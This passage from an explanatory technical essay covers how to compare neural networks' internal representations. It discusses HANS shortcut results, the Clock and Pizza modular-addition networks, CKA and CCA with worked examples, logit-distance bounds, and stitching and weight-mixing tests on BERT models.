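| New examples from MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shared words, shortcut right | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, shared words, shortcut wrong | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS accepts only two answers, implied or not implied, so guessing gives 50%. The best model's 55% covers only the hard pairs, where the right answer is "not implied", and should be averaged with its score on the easy pairs. A model that always answers "implied" gets every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong, for an average of 50%. A model with 55% on the hard pairs and 96% on the easy ones averages about 75%, so the best models had learned part of the skill. The worst had learned almost none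 of it, and no model could handle passive sentences.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that many minima of the loss fit the training data equally well, and that the one a run reaches therefore depends on chance.

Agreement is a stricter comparison than accuracy, because two models can be right about different examples. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial case in which two classifiers both had 94% accuracy but agreed on only 45% of the possible inputs. Models that agree on test data can still disagree on other inputs. When the researchers compared pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 datasets, several pairs agreed on more than 80% of the test examples but on less than 30% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. Random inputs make sense for tables of numbers, but most random strings of words would be meaningless, so for language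 researchers need a designed test such as HANS.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Some networks with different internal solutions answer every possible question correctly, so no test of their answers can tell them apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, where numbers wrap around after 58 as hours do after 12. The task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The researchers compared a one-layer transformer with a variant whose constant attention weights gave both numbers equal weight. Both reached 100% validation accuracy.

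Both networks placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues describe two methods. In the Clock method, the network adds angles. For example, ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, or one o'clock.

In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the center of the clock as the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 12 and 1. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is on, which is hard near the center, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is 0.97 of the way from the center to the rim, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26. For opposite hours, such as 4 and 10, the midpoint is exactly at the center.

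The two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle one unit covers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the center. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to distinguish the networks.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
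|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in a and in b | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

All three results fit the Pizza method for the constant-attention network and the Clock method for the other. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of answers right and failed completely at certain values of a − b. The full network avoids these failures by combining several circles that are weak at different values. As the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock.

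Later researchers dispute that Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same two trained networks, analyzing as a group all the neurons that used a given circle. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation. In a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the neurons' inputs formed a doughnut-shaped surface that needed four dimensions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

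The differences in the table are still real, so the networks do not compute their scores in exactly the same way. Whether their internal solutions count as different depends on how much detail we use to describe a solution. Choosing a similarity measure also means choosing how much detail to compare.

### Centered kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two patterns. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and the method doesn't require formulas like those for Clock and Pizza.

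Let X hold one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y do the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose three tiny networks read four sentence pairs, which cover every combination of high or low word overlap and matching or differing word order.

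- Network A has one neuron for overlap and one for order, each with the value +1 or −1.
- Network B has only the overlap neuron.
- Network C has both, but its overlap neuron has the values +10 and −10.

To compare A with B, we multiply the values of each neuron in A by those of B's neuron and add up the products over the four inputs. A's overlap neuron gives 4 and its order neuron gives 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. Comparing A with itself gives √(4² + 4²) = 5.66, and comparing B with itself gives 4. The CKA is therefore 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71.

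| Networks compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.71 |
| A and C | 0.71 |
| B and C | 1.00 |

Network C encodes word order as reliably as A does. Yet C is almost identical to B by CKA, even though B encodes no information about order. Large activations dominate the CKA score, much as common tokens dominate a mean loss.

A network's CKA score stays the same if we reorder its neurons, rotate or reflect the whole set of activations, multiply them all by the same number, or add a constant to any neuron's activations. The score changes if we stretch some directions more than others, as in network C. An older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is unaffected by any linear change that can be undone, so A and C would be identical under CCA.

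The stricter definition has a practical advantage. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks that differed only in their random seed, while several common measures could not.

But CKA is also easy to disturb. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input's activations in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. The researchers could also give several layers almost any CKA values they chose while barely affecting the network's behavior. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that duplicating features changes the score as well, and that a score applies only to the inputs in the finite sample used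 to compute it. If that sample contains no sentences on which the shortcut fails, a high CKA is little evidence of how the networks represent such sentences.

### Different representations with the same output

The example of network C has a more general form. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks. The hidden activations for an input x are h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations become Qh, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. Network A turns into network C if its first layer multiplies the overlap value by 10 and its second layer divides it by 10. The CKA between A and C is only 0.71, although they give the same answer to every input.

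Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every set of weights that reaches the lowest possible squared error on a training set. The formulas require the hidden layer to be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, but they hold for any data and training method. Such a network can stretch its activations and can also store information that has no effect on its output. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belonged in a hierarchy. The researchers then chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing any output.

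They also moved the weights of several networks at random among these solutions and compared the networks as they changed. They first used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, is based on similarities between pairs of inputs. For the least constrained solutions, its scores rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. The second method predicted one network's activations from another's with a linear formula. Its success depended more on the types of solution than on whether the functions matched, because activations full of irrelevant information predict many things well.

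Good performance on new data doesn't remove this freedom, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does. For suitably scaled noise and P training examples, the expected loss is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where X now holds the inputs and c doesn't depend on the weights. Large activations and large output weights therefore make a network fragile. If network A's output weights are both 1, the first two terms add up to 8 + 2 = 10. For network C they come to 404 + 1.01, or about 405. All the solutions that minimize this expression have the same similarities between pairs of inputs, so CKA would rate them as identical. Resistance to weight noise is also what a flat loss means, the property that went with better results among language models of equal pretraining loss.

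These formulas describe which solutions exist, but training may favor some of them. Networks that start from small random weights often end up with representations that reflect the task. Still, nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs with different internal representations. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, but the similarities between its activations no longer reflected the digits. The researchers could also add neurons that had no effect on the output.

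Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but behave differently because their last layers differ. Suppose we change network A's output weights to 1 for overlap and 0 for order. Its hidden activations stay the same, so its CKA with the original is still 1, but it now answers by the overlap shortcut, as B does. Similar activations therefore can't prove that a network has a skill. Edits like those to the taxi model's map can show whether a network uses the information in its activations.

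### Similar predictions and the last hidden layer

A language model's probabilities reveal more about its insides than its top answers do. A theorem makes this precise for models of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer for input x, and g(y) is a list of weights for the label or token y. This form covers GPT-style language models and most classifiers. Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and that in one of them the f vectors and the differences between the g vectors each span the whole space. The two models' last-layer activations are then the same up to an invertible linear transformation. CCA would score them as identical, though CKA might not.

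The condition on directions excludes the elephants. If every direction affects the output, the network has nowhere to store information that the output ignores.

Separately trained models never match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that even when two models' output probabilities nearly match, their activations can still be very different. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss from using one model's probabilities to predict data that follow the other's.

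| Model | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

Both models choose "cat", and both have a loss of 0.002 nats. The KL divergence is

0.0019 × ln 19 − 0.0001 × ln 19 = 0.0053 nats

But the order of the unlikely labels suggests that model 1 places cats near dogs and model 2 places them near trucks. Nielsen and colleagues use this kind of rearrangement in their proof. They take a model with more labels than dimensions in its last layer and reassign its g vectors to different labels, moving each input's activations along with its label. They choose a reassignment for which no linear change can turn the original activations into the new ones. Then they lengthen all the g vectors in both models. Both models give the same labels higher probabilities, so the divergence between them shrinks toward zero while their activations don't change.

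So if each input has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and have activations that are far from linearly related. The researchers saw signs of this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Some of their trained classifiers performed about equally well but had quite dissimilar activations, apparently for the same reason as in the proof. In synthetic experiments, wider networks tended to have more similar activations, so the worst cases may become less common as networks grow.

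*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that closeness in logits does give a guarantee about representational similarity. Logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) that the model turns into probabilities. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits, shifted so that each list averages zero, the squared logit distance is the average of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² over the inputs. In the cat example, two of the three logits differ by ln 19 = 2.94, so the distance for that photo is 4.16. If both models' small probabilities shrink a thousandfold, the KL divergence falls to about 0.000005 nats, but the logit distance stays at 4.16.

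The average CCA correlation between the two networks' last layers provably approaches 1 as the logit distance shrinks, provided both layers have the same number of dimensions, m. The guarantee is weaker when the logits hardly vary in one of those m directions, because a small difference in logits could then correspond to a large difference in activations.

KL divergence gives a guarantee only if no probability is ever below some minimum τ, which must be less than 1/3. In that case,

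(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,257, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 nats would allow a squared logit distance of more than 200,000. Nielsen and colleagues accept that this bound is too loose to be useful.

They also tested what this means for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Students are usually trained to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher. On synthetic data and two image datasets, students trained to match the teacher's logits instead had activations more similar to the teacher's. On one of the image datasets, SUB, linear classifiers could read visual attributes from the activations of a logit-trained student but did very badly with a KL-trained one. A developer who compared the students with the teacher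 only by KL divergence could miss this difference.

These theorems cover only the last hidden layer. They also assume that the networks' outputs are similar, so they don't apply when the outputs match on the test data but diverge elsewhere, as the BERT models' outputs did.

### Separating the BERT models without HANS

Since the BERT models behave differently on HANS, their activations or weights might reveal this difference on ordinary data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used only ordinary MNLI examples to compare the ten models that did best on the hard word-overlap pairs with the ten that did worst.

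One test was stitching, in which the early layers of one model feed directly into the later layers of another. Accuracy hardly changed when both models came from the same group, but it dropped significantly when they came from different groups and the join was more than about three-quarters of the way through the network. CKA also distinguished pairs within a group from pairs across groups, but only in the later layers. All the models seem to build similar features in their early layers and diverge near the output.

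This is good evidence that CKA can detect a missing skill without examples that test for it. But the researchers used HANS scores to form the groups, left out the 80 models in between, and did not try to sort the models automatically.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did sort them, using the weights instead of the activations. They mixed the weights of two models A and B in varying proportions,

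θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. If both models have a loss of 0.45 and an even mixture has a loss of 0.60, there is a barrier of 0.15 between them. As a measure of distance, the researchers used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line from A to B, and they let a standard clustering method divide the models into two groups.

Models in the same group had low barriers between them, and the groups largely matched the models' results on the hard word-overlap pairs. Group membership predicted those results much better than the flatness of the loss around each model. The method also worked on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On that task, most models stayed in the same group as training went on, and those near the middle of a group moved further in. A developer might therefore be able to spot a shortcut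 early in a run.

The group that did better on word overlap also relied on a shortcut, though one that requires some grasp of syntax. Its models tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". Finding two groups shows that the models have different solutions, but only a behavioral probe can show which group, if either, has the target capability. Juneja and colleagues also found that ordinary MNLI performance differed significantly between the groups, so the standard scores did slightly reflect the difference.

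Mixing weights works here because all the models started from the same pretrained BERT. In networks with different starting points, the same neuron may have different functions, and a barrier might reflect only that. Image classifiers usually fall into a single group once researchers match their neurons, so the method may not work for data other than text.

### Choosing a reference model

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared models' activations with those of the most accurate model and checked whether less similar models were less accurate. Among BERT models fine-tuned with different random seeds, every similarity measure it tested correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy, but CKA had the weakest correlation. The survey of similarity measures reports that orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures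 the remaining distance, generally tracked changes in behavior better than CKA. Across other tests, no measure was consistently best.

It is hard to say how high a similarity score should be. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, whereas stitching gives a change in performance. A low similarity score may also be unrelated to ability. Brown and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-2.8B were unusually dissimilar to those of other large Pythia models, although loss and benchmark scores improve fairly steadily with size across the family. Parts of the model's architecture also break the family's pattern, which may explain the low similarity. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that CKA grouped networks by architecture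 even when they had trained on the same task.

A high similarity score can come from shared training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image and language models on datasets that overlapped to varying degrees. In nearly every setting, more overlap led to more similar activations. They also trained pairs of classifiers on identical images of colored shapes and digits, changing only which features the labels described. Activations became more similar as the labels shared more features, so the score also partly reflects what a network has learned to do.

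A model without the target capability could still score high when compared with a reference model that has it, because both were trained on the same text. To judge the score, a developer needs to compare the reference with other models trained on that text, including some that have the capability and some that have failed a behavioral test for it.
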